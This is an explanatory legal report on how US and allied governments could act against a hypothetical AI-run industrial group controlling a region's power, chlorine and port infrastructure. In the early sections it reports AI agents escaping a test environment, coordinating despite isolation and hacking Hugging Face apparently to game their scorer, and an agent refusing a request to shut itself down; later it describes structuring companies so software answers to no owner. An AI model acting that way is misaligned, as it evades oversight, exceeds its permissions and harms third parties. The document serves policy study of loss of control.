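# Legal powers of the United States and its allies over an AI-run industrial group that controls a region's infrastructure

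## The situation, and the law needed to judge a response

An AI-run industrial group is a set of companies and plants whose purchasing, finance and operations are directed by AI systems, regardless of which humans own it on paper. It would be a non-state actor, meaning an organisation that is not a government and does not act for one. Governments would have their usual reasons for watching a large company, and another if its plants were critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, ports and other systems whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Congress has passed many statutes for dealing with dangerous plants, dishonest owners, foreign adversaries and emergencies, but it wrote nearly all of them assuming that a human decides what a company does. The legal problem is how far those statutes apply when no human does, and what allied governments could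 add with their own laws.

As of December 2026, no AI-run industrial group is known to control a region's infrastructure. The known businesses run by AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through software tools, without step-by-step instruction) are small: a shop, a café, vending machines and a software start-up. They provide little evidence about heavy industry, where a private owner has little reason to publicise how much it has delegated. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reports that AI in critical infrastructure mostly monitors equipment, predicts maintenance needs and supports human decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen would accept full automation for tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, but would require human approval before an AI system restores service after a failure. They also note that the European Union's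 AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation of infrastructure, but requires designs that let people oversee the system.

### Businesses that AI agents already run

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and prints, is the clearest example. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, gave an agent called Luna internet access, a corporate card and a budget of $100,000, and told it to set up a shop and run it profitably. Luna chose the stock, set prices and hours and picked the staff. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs also has a café in Sweden run in a similar way, where a lead agent oversees sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The café passed a labour inspection, though the account in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*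 (Lichtenberg, 2026) is largely the founder's own. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, as an experiment. AI agents held posts from head of sales to chief technology officer, and Ratliff served as chief executive alongside an AI co-chief (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*).

Luna holds none of the legal positions that normally go with running a shop. The founders had to sign the lease themselves, according to one of them quoted in NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works there. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after the lab told it to look up an attendance policy that Luna had written and then lost track of. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.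 A court or an inspector can therefore take a complaint about the shop to Andon Labs, which can take back Luna's corporate card.

Shortly before a business conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists from the magazine Fortune tried out Vendo, another Andon agent. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused when one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The journalist had no authority over Vendo, so its owner may have wanted it to refuse. An official who got the same answer from an AI system at a power plant could not tell from the answer alone whether the system was following its owner's instructions or had stopped following anyone's.

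### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not know what its agents were doing in July 2026, whereas the owner in the shop case did. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment, with some safeguards off. Starting on 8 July, agents in the test exploited a flaw in an internal software service and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and made the link public the next day.

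The figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry that OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to carry out. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, seemingly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and recipients often passed work further down. The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data. The counts are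 estimates, but the division of labour among the agents on the board is well documented.

The law professor Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its defences may not fully explain why the intrusion ended, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July and could not establish why. No public authority stopped the intrusion. OpenAI, which owned the agents, did not stop it either, because it did not know at the time that they were attacking anyone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this among the main findings. There had been warnings, including one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind, and the on-call responders advised that there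 was no need to stop the run.

The case is legally interesting because ownership was never in doubt. OpenAI ran the test, employed the responders and could shut the agents down. A court order served on OpenAI on 12 July would have reached the right company, but the company would not have known what the order was about.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Broadly, the term means that human oversight no longer constrains an AI system, which is close to the wording of RAND, a US research organisation. The stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The July episode fits the broad definition for some days and probably fails the strict one. Stix,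 Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions in use, found no agreement, and proposed degrees instead, from deviations that are easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control that people can still reverse at great cost, to human extinction. The broad definition is more useful for judging legal powers because a government would want to act before recovery became very costly.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system tries to undermine the people in charge of it, from accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI systems so heavily that they can no longer run things without them. A series of sensible business decisions could lead to accidental loss of control over an industrial group, and officials might have to act before they knew which kind they faced.

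### The Gulf case

The Gulf case is an invented example. An AI-run industrial group on the US Gulf Coast owns a 900 MW gas-fired power plant that supplies 40% of the region's electricity, a chlorine plant, a port terminal and a 150 MW data centre. The AI systems that direct the group run in the data centre, which has its own generators and 72 hours of fuel. The group has $3 billion in yearly revenue, 2,500 workers and customers in three allied countries.

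These facts limit any response. If 900 MW is 40% of supply, the region draws about 2,250 MW, and few regions could replace 40% of their supply at short notice. Stopping the power plant would cut power to homes and hospitals immediately, while the data centre could run for three more days on its own fuel. A careless shutdown of the chlorine plant could release poisonous gas or disrupt the disinfection of drinking water. Any government that took over the plants would need most of the 2,500 workers to stay, because they know the equipment.

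Owning such a group means being listed in a company register and holding the rights that go with it, above all the right to appoint directors. Operating control depends on who holds the passwords to the plant's control systems, who can release payments, and whose instructions suppliers and shift managers follow. Ownership and operating control normally stay together because the directors appoint the people who hold the passwords, but they can separate gradually. The owners may authorize the AI systems to buy fuel, then to pay for it, then to hire staff. Nobody replaces the managers who leave, and suppliers get used to taking instructions by email from a customer that always pays on time. An owner who later wants to reverse a decision can then send the instruction only through the system that made the decision.

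The case has three versions, which differ only in who owns the group and whom the AI systems obey:

- In version A there is a human owner whom US officials can find and serve with papers, and the AI systems still follow that owner's instructions.
- In version B the owners are in the United States and their names are on the register, but the AI systems do not obey them.
- In version C a foreign holding company owns the group, and no human directs it.

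Version A is delegation on a very large scale, not a loss of control, and Andon Market is a small-scale case of it. In all three versions, the group has so far broken some laws but attacked nobody. The arguments for armed force are much weaker without an attack. The example does not specify which laws the group broke, which will matter because forfeiture (the loss of property to the government because of its link to an offence) depends on the particular offence.

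### Four points of US law

The US government needs legal authority to act against the Gulf group, however alarming the group is. A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an order that exceeds them. A president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

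No federal statute specifically provides for stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. He reads American state AI laws as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, but conferring no power to interrupt operations. The US government used an export-control order to force two models of the AI company Anthropic offline in June 2026. A lawyer in the Gulf case would likewise have to rely on statutes on electricity, chemicals, ports, trade and money, each with its own agency in charge. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues asked the federal government to settle which department does what in an AI emergency, because the risks involve several departments.

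Congress can legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists, such as regulating interstate commerce, while the states have a general power to protect health and safety. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, but the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot compel state officers to carry out a federal programme. The Gulf group is subject to both federal and state regulation. Under the Federal Power Act, a federal commission regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and the states keep most of the authority over power plants.

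Company law is also mostly state law. A draft bill in Delaware, due before the legislature in January 2027, would allow a company managed by an AI agent to own property and go to court in its own name, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee has demanded safety assessments and warned of federal legislation if they are unsatisfactory. Until Congress acts, a single state could change who or what may lawfully manage a company that operates in many others.

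Regulating, freezing, seizing and destroying property are subject to different legal tests. A power to inspect the chlorine plant does not include a power to run it, and freezing the group's bank accounts does not transfer ownership of the money to the government. The tests below are simplified.

| Act | Effect on the owner | What the government generally has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | Keeps title and possession, but must meet conditions or halt an activity | A statute that covers the activity, and reasons that the evidence supports |
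| Freeze, or "block" | Keeps title, but nobody may deal in the property without a licence | Under the main sanctions statute, a declared national emergency over a largely foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property |
| Seize | Loses possession, and sometimes title | A specific statute or a court order; compensation if the government takes the property for public use, or proof of a link to an offence if it claims forfeiture |
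| Destroy | Loses the property for good | Usually an immediate danger that milder measures would not meet, or a lawful use of armed force |

Version C may be easier to sanction than version B, even though it looks the most alarming of the three. Its holding company is foreign (second row), which may open sanctions powers that are much harder to use against version B's purely domestic owners.

Courts and agencies direct their orders at property or at persons, which in law include companies. They cannot usefully direct them at software, because judges enforce orders with fines and, in the end, jail, and neither works on a program that US law does not treat as a legal person. An order meant for the AI therefore has to go to somebody who holds a password, a fuel contract or the lease on a server. Failing that, the government can bring an in rem action, a court case against the property itself,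 which requires no human defendant.

Even a valid order to the right person may not be enough. Perez argues that control of AI agents is spread among many actors, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He reviewed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means, and less often the legal authority. Two language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are rough, but the finding fits the Gulf case reasonably well. The owner in version A can comply with a court order by giving an instruction. The owners in version B could do everything the order required and the plants would keep running. In version C there may be nobody in the country to receive the order, which leaves the government only the property to act against.

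## Find out who owns the plants and whom an order can bind

A government lawyer who checked the Gulf group's deeds, permits and fuel contracts would find them in the names of companies. US law lets companies own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and an AI system that directs a company can do all of this through it without being a legal person itself. If the AI orders a turbine, the company is the buyer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, expressly allows automated systems to form contracts that no human has reviewed. It is less clear whether a company needs any humans behind it.

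### Companies without human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software could operate through a limited liability company (LLC) that has no owners at all. The owners of an LLC are its "members", and a private contract, the operating agreement, governs how the company acts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

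1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The software then directs a company that is a legal person but has no owner who can overrule the software. The company must still obey regulators, and a state can sue to dissolve it. The company would also need a lawyer, because a court can enter a default judgment against a defendant that does not respond. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain one in advance.

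Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue with no members. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the same statute's sections on dissolution. The model LLC act that several states have followed by default dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Virginia sets no default limit. Even dissolution would not end the company at once, because it begins a winding-up that can last for years and that non-members may manage.

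Scherer's broader objection is that no legislature intended such a result and that courts would reject it as absurd. Bayern answers that a challenge would probably come late, after the company had dealt with many innocent people. In his example, neighbours discover that a robot's company owns the house next door. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the company is dissolved. The argument is persuasive for a house but weaker for the Gulf group's power plant, where a court would have strong public reasons to look for grounds to intervene. The rules on memberless companies were also meant only to let people form a company before its owners were ready to join. Neither scholar could point to a real dispute over an AI-run company of this kind, so officials should not assume that a court would treat one as void.

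Bayern also describes variants that avoid the question. Two LLCs can own each other after the founder leaves both. A company can also have members who cannot act. For example, the founder recruits 1,000 strangers, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 to vote against everything. Four like-minded people who require unanimity and promise one another not to interfere would be nearly as effective. A similar agreement might make the owners in version B powerless by contract, not only in practice. Officials would have to read the operating agreement to find out, and companies do not normally file it with the state.

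*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) extends the argument well beyond LLCs. LoPucki argues that most types of company in most countries can be used to create an algorithmic entity, a legal entity that no human controls. Such an entity would give software an ordinary business identity, so people could trade with it without knowing that no human was in charge. It could also move to another jurisdiction if the rules became stricter. States compete for company registrations and often do not know who controls the companies they register, so LoPucki doubts that any one government could regulate the practice. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because they cannot be arrested. The Gulf group would have fewer of these advantages, because its power plant and port terminal need permits and cannot move, even if its holding company moves abroad on paper.

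### Laws that deny or extend legal status

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. These laws would make little difference in the Gulf case, because the legal person there is a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more relevant because it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors, officers or managers. It might not apply to companies formed elsewhere, since courts generally apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal affairs. Delaware already requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but it has no such rule for the managers of an LLC. The draft Delaware bill on AI-managed companies would go in the opposite direction from Ohio's.

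Argentina's government has proposed the most ambitious law of this kind, in a bill it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Article 14, which MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes, defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. The company would be liable with its own assets for damage its systems caused. Its name would have to include the word "Automated", according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The original text allowed AI agents to fill the board, iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports, but the legal person would be the company, not the AI.

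The bill would also recognise companies that run on programmed rules recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. This is the bill's most autonomous format, but according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

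President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to deal with. He has a point about registration, since US officials could identify a company with "Automated" in its name more easily than an LLC whose operating agreement is private. The main objection is about responsibility after a serious loss or a crime. According to Minutouno's *No hay imputación sin personas*, a judge and a prosecutor told senators that nobody can be held responsible without an identifiable human. Argentina's main industry association asked the Senate to drop both kinds of company.

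In August 2026 the government conceded that each automated company should have a responsible human, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The following month more than 30 civil-society organisations sent the Senate a letter asking it to remove the provisions entirely. They objected to a representative who has the title but does no documented supervision, according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026). C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reports that the promised amendments had still not appeared. At the start of October the bill was still before the Senate, so it was not in force and senators could change it.

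If the original text became law, the holding company in version C could be an Argentine company with no human on its board. An amended law would give US officials the name of a person, but that person would be in Argentina and might have no practical influence over the AI systems.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans must own. Every act of the company would need a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or payment made without the certificate would have no legal effect. Officials could then trace each valid act to the owner, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

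The certificate would solve much of the tracing problem, but it would not make the AI systems in version B obey their owners. Arbel and colleagues expect this kind of failure, but argue that an A-corp that could lose its assets would still have a reason to obey the law, because AIs need money and equipment to reach their goals. This argument depends on the AI systems responding to financial loss much as a business does, and a government could not safely assume that about a system already ignoring its owners.

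### Tracing the owners and the people with access

Company registers are the easiest place to start, but they may contain little. An LLC's public filing typically gives its name, its address and its registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company in that state. Many agents are firms that represent thousands of companies and know almost nothing about them. Delaware requires a company to give its agent the name of a human contact, and officials could obtain that name with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony.

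Companies formed in the United States no longer have to tell the Treasury who their beneficial owners are, meaning the humans who ultimately own or control them. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American ones through an interim rule, which it can revise without new legislation. Foreign companies registered to do business in a state must still report, but they need not name owners who are US persons. The holding company in version C might not have to report at all if it only held shares in American subsidiaries.

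The exemption probably matters less for the Gulf group than for a small shell company, because Congress had already exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in yearly US revenue and a physical office in the country. The group's main operating companies would easily have qualified.

Even a complete report might not identify anyone useful. Knobel, of the campaign group Tax Justice Network, points out in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* that two companies that own each other often conceal a human who signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts. If an AI makes the decisions, there may be no such person. Knobel would count anyone who benefits from the company as a beneficial owner. That would help find the people who receive the Gulf group's profits, but it would not help much if the AI systems reinvested all the profits in the plants.

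Bank records are probably better evidence of control. Since 2018 a Treasury rule has required banks to identify any individual who owns 25% or more of a company customer, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Banks also know who can authorise payments and which accounts the money comes from. Federal agencies can get these records fairly easily, because the Right to Financial Privacy Act protects individuals and small partnerships but not companies.

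Industrial plants also leave records that a shell company would not. A large source of air pollution needs a permit, and a "responsible official" must certify the reports that the permit requires. A port terminal subject to federal security rules must have a named security officer. These people may not own any of the site, but they have accepted duties in their own names and probably know who runs it.

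Investigators could then use subpoenas to find out who has operating control. They would ask the payroll firm for the names of shift managers, the software suppliers for a list of administrator accounts, and the fuel supplier for the instructions it received. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps company records cannot withhold them on the ground of self-incrimination. But the AI systems may hold the only copies of some records, so investigators should ask outside firms for the same information.

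### Liability of the people around the AI

A company's owners normally risk only the money they invested. A court may hold them liable for what the company owes if they used it as a front, for example by mixing its money with their own. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for pollution at a subsidiary's plant merely because it controls the subsidiary, but may be liable if it operated the plant itself. This distinction would be hard to apply in version C because the same AI systems might run both the foreign parent and the American plants. There might be no evidence of which company they were acting for when they opened a valve.

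Directors in name only have less protection than they may expect, because directors must make a real effort to oversee the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim against an ice-cream maker's directors, who were accused of having no system for monitoring food safety. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a regulator usually cannot enforce it. The threat of such a claim could still persuade a nominal director to cooperate.

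The AI's developer is easier to find and can probably pay damages. A claimant would generally have to show that the system was defective or that the developer was careless, and the developer could blame whoever connected the system to a chlorine plant. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot go ahead, but that case did not involve an industrial system that its customer had modified.

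Suppliers of gas, computing or spare parts are not generally liable for what a customer does with them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court read an anti-terrorism statute to require conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and other claims of aiding a wrong usually require knowledge of it. A written warning from the government would make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance, so officials should send one early.

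### Crimes that require intent

Civil penalties for pollution often don't require proof of anyone's state of mind, but most serious crimes do, which makes an AI-run company hard to convict of them. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have convicted companies by attributing to them the acts and intentions of their agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. If no human formed the intention, there may be no intention to attribute to the company.

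Suppose the Gulf group's AI systems send false emissions figures to a regulator. The official who certifies the report believes the figures, the owners never see them, and each engineer checks only one instrument, which works correctly. A prosecutor who must prove that someone knowingly made a false statement has no obvious defendant. Bayern leaves open whether memberless companies would make fraud harder to police for this reason.

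Prosecutors would have some ways around the problem. They could show that the official suspected the figures were false and deliberately avoided checking, which courts treat as knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but this helps only if their combined knowledge is enough. Some offences require only negligence. Under certain public-welfare statutes, a manager can be guilty without knowing of the violation, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about a supermarket chain's rat-infested warehouse.

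*Park* would suit version A best, because the owner could have corrected the violation. Under the same decision, defendants can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and the owners in version B would do so. The prosecution would then have to show that they gave up control carelessly. That could take years, and a conviction would not return control of the plants to anyone.

### Serving an order in versions A, B and C

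An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can bind people other than the company it names. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it also binds the company's officers, agents and employees, and others who actively cooperate with them, once they have actual notice of it. This is useful against a group with a large workforce, because a control-room operator who receives a copy and knowingly helps the company disobey risks punishment for contempt of court.

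In version A, officials would serve the order on the owner in person and on the company through its registered agent. The owner could then pass it on to the AI systems. The order should describe the conduct and the equipment in detail, because an owner who has delegated this much may not know what the systems are doing. OpenAI, for example, did not know what its systems were doing during the Hugging Face intrusion.

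Officials could serve the owners just as easily in version B, but an order to stop the AI would achieve little. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983) the Supreme Court confirmed that current inability to comply is a defence to civil contempt, though the person claiming it must produce evidence. A better order would tell the owners to use the legal rights they still have. They could appoint new directors, who could withdraw the AI's authority to make payments, warn fuel suppliers not to accept its orders and send written instructions to the workers. The bank and the suppliers deal with the company, so they should follow its lawful directors even if the AI systems object. This would not work if the operating agreement had removed the owners' rights. The government would then need a court to put someone else in charge.

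Version C would not necessarily prevent the government from serving court papers. The plants probably belong to American subsidiaries with registered agents, and in Texas, for example, the secretary of state can accept papers for a company whose agent cannot be found. Service on a subsidiary may also count as service on the foreign parent where state law treats the subsidiary as its agent, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988). If nobody answered, the court could enter a default judgment, which would let the government pursue the group's property but would not put anyone in control of the plants.

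In version C, the workers and outside contractors with passwords or physical access to the equipment would be most able to carry out an order. Some might be willing to act as soon as they saw a judge's signature, but others might hesitate if the AI systems still ran the payroll, or might find that their passwords no longer worked. Before serving the order, officials should find out which workers can operate the plants by hand, because the AI systems could dismiss those workers or cancel their access as soon as the order arrived.

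## Declare an emergency and decide which agency leads

Once officials knew who could carry out an order, they would need the legal power to issue one. Declaring an emergency might not give them that power. US law provides for several kinds of emergency, and most of the declarations release money or public staff without letting anyone command a private company.

### National emergencies

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders declared one over AI in a speech on 2 December 2026, but this did not change any law (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The Act does not define an emergency, so a president could probably declare one over the Gulf group even though it has not attacked anyone.

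*Presidential emergency powers, explained* (Wirkus, 2026) describes an emergency declaration as temporary access to powers that Congress has already approved. Under section 1631 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use an emergency power until the president specifies the statute that contains it, either in the declaration or in an executive order. A declaration that only described the danger would not authorise the use of any of these powers. The government has to publish these documents, so the group's AI systems could read which powers officials planned to use.

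The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, has identified 137 statutory powers that a president's emergency declaration may make available and another 13 that require a declaration by Congress. Each has its own conditions, and many would be useless in the Gulf case, such as the one President Trump used for the border wall, which lets the military pay for construction projects. Presidents mostly declare national emergencies to impose sanctions. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, was the primary law in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the Act. Since IEEPA requires a largely foreign threat, a declaration would help most in version C.

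A national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents can renew an emergency indefinitely, and they have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency with a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress voted to end the border-wall emergency, but it continued because Trump vetoed the resolution, according to the Brennan Center. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 with President Biden's signature. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but a simple majority would not be enough to end an emergency that Trump wanted to keep.

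### Disaster aid and cyber incidents

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets the president declare a major disaster or an emergency. A "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An "emergency" is any occasion on which the president decides that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. In 2016 President Obama declared an emergency over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, but the federal government refused to declare a major disaster because the contamination did not meet the definition. An explosion at the Gulf group's chlorine plant could be a major disaster. AI systems that ignored their owners could at most justify an emergency declaration, and probably only if they threatened the supply of power or water.

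The governor normally has to ask for either declaration and explain why the state cannot cope alone. The president can declare an emergency without a request if the main responsibility is federal, as President Clinton did after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. That exception would be harder to use for privately owned plants. Once a declaration is made, the Act would let federal agencies provide generators, drinking water, staff and money, but would not authorize them to run the group's power plant.

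The secretary of homeland security can separately declare a significant cyber incident under section 677b of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The secretary must first find that a specific incident has happened or is about to happen, and that other resources are probably insufficient. The secretary must personally make the declaration, after consulting the National Cyber Director. It lasts up to 120 days, is renewable, and opens a special response fund. Its purpose under section 677 is to give voluntary help to organisations outside the federal government, so it would not let officials enter the Gulf data centre against the company's wishes.

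There may be no incident to declare, because federal cyber law generally defines one as something that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority". In version A, the AI systems have the owner's permission to use every computer they control. In version B, the owners could withdraw that permission, and the AI systems' continued use of the computers might then count as an incident. Version C is the hardest to classify because no human is giving or refusing permission.

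### A governor's power over private property

A governor may have a more direct power than the president. Under the Texas Disaster Act, the governor can commandeer or use private property if necessary to cope with a disaster, and the state must pay compensation. The definition of a disaster includes man-made causes and mentions energy emergencies and cybersecurity events. A declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it. Louisiana's governor has a similar power to commandeer property.

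The governor would still need to show a threat of widespread or severe damage. A threat to 40% of the region's electricity would probably be enough, but an AI running the company would not be enough by itself. These laws suit trucks and buildings better than a chlorine plant, which the state could not operate without the group's workers. Compensation could also be expensive, because the group takes in about $8 million a day. Under *Printz*, federal officials could only ask the governor to use this power.

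### Which agency would lead

No single agency is responsible for an AI-run industrial group. For cyber incidents, a 2016 presidential directive makes the FBI the lead agency for investigation and the Department of Homeland Security the lead agency for helping the victim, a job that now belongs to the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This division assumes that the attacker and the victim are different organisations, but in the Gulf case they may be the same company.

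Federal policy also assigns each infrastructure sector to an agency that coordinates and advises the companies in that sector. The Gulf group operates in several sectors, so it would have several such agencies.

| Department or agency | Likely role in the Gulf case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, including CISA and the Coast Guard | Cyber assistance; coordination for the chlorine plant, data centre and port | CISA's binding directives do not cover ordinary private companies |
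| FBI | Criminal investigation, searches and evidence | Needs a suspected federal crime, and usually a warrant to search |
| Energy | Electricity supply and contact with grid operators | Knows the grid better than the AI systems |
| Commerce | Testing the AI models; controls on exports | Export controls reach the models' developer more easily than a power plant |
| Defense | Support that civilian agencies request | Faces legal limits on law enforcement inside the country |

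The White House would probably have to choose the lead agency. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a July 2026 overview, places the White House at the centre of the government's work on AI security. It also notes that neither of the president's two main AI security documents from June mentioned export controls, which became a large part of the policy debate within weeks. Commerce's June order against Anthropic's models relied on those controls. An agency with a usable statute may therefore end up leading in practice, regardless of the plans. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that in August a group of senators asked the administration which agencies decide on such restrictions and under what authority.

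### What the 2026 orders and task forces assign

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, is mainly about cyber defence. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs CISA to issue directives for civilian government networks and the attorney general to prioritise crimes that involve AI and hacking. It also directs the Treasury to lead the creation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, using existing authorities. The order asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, but this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

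The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Spencer Fane reports that the 1 August deadline for the testing framework passed without public confirmation that the framework existed. Even a complete framework would cover only the release of new models, and the Gulf group could be running on models that had been on the market for years.

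The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the order, directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. They must also generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which gives them leverage over the Gulf group only if it sells to the government. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not assign the job to any agency. A classified annex, which the memorandum called for within 90 days, may be more specific.

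Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump describing its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group will also consider how agencies could respond better with their existing authorities.

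After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the force's leaders told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. No federal statute appears to support this demand. The force's charter proposes only to examine whether reporting should be a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which also quotes Democrats who objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative. They are right that the force cannot command a company, but the president does not need a new statute to decide which agency should lead.

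In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. This approach works best when the developer also runs the system, as Anthropic did. The Gulf group, however, is a customer and may have heavily modified the models since it bought them.

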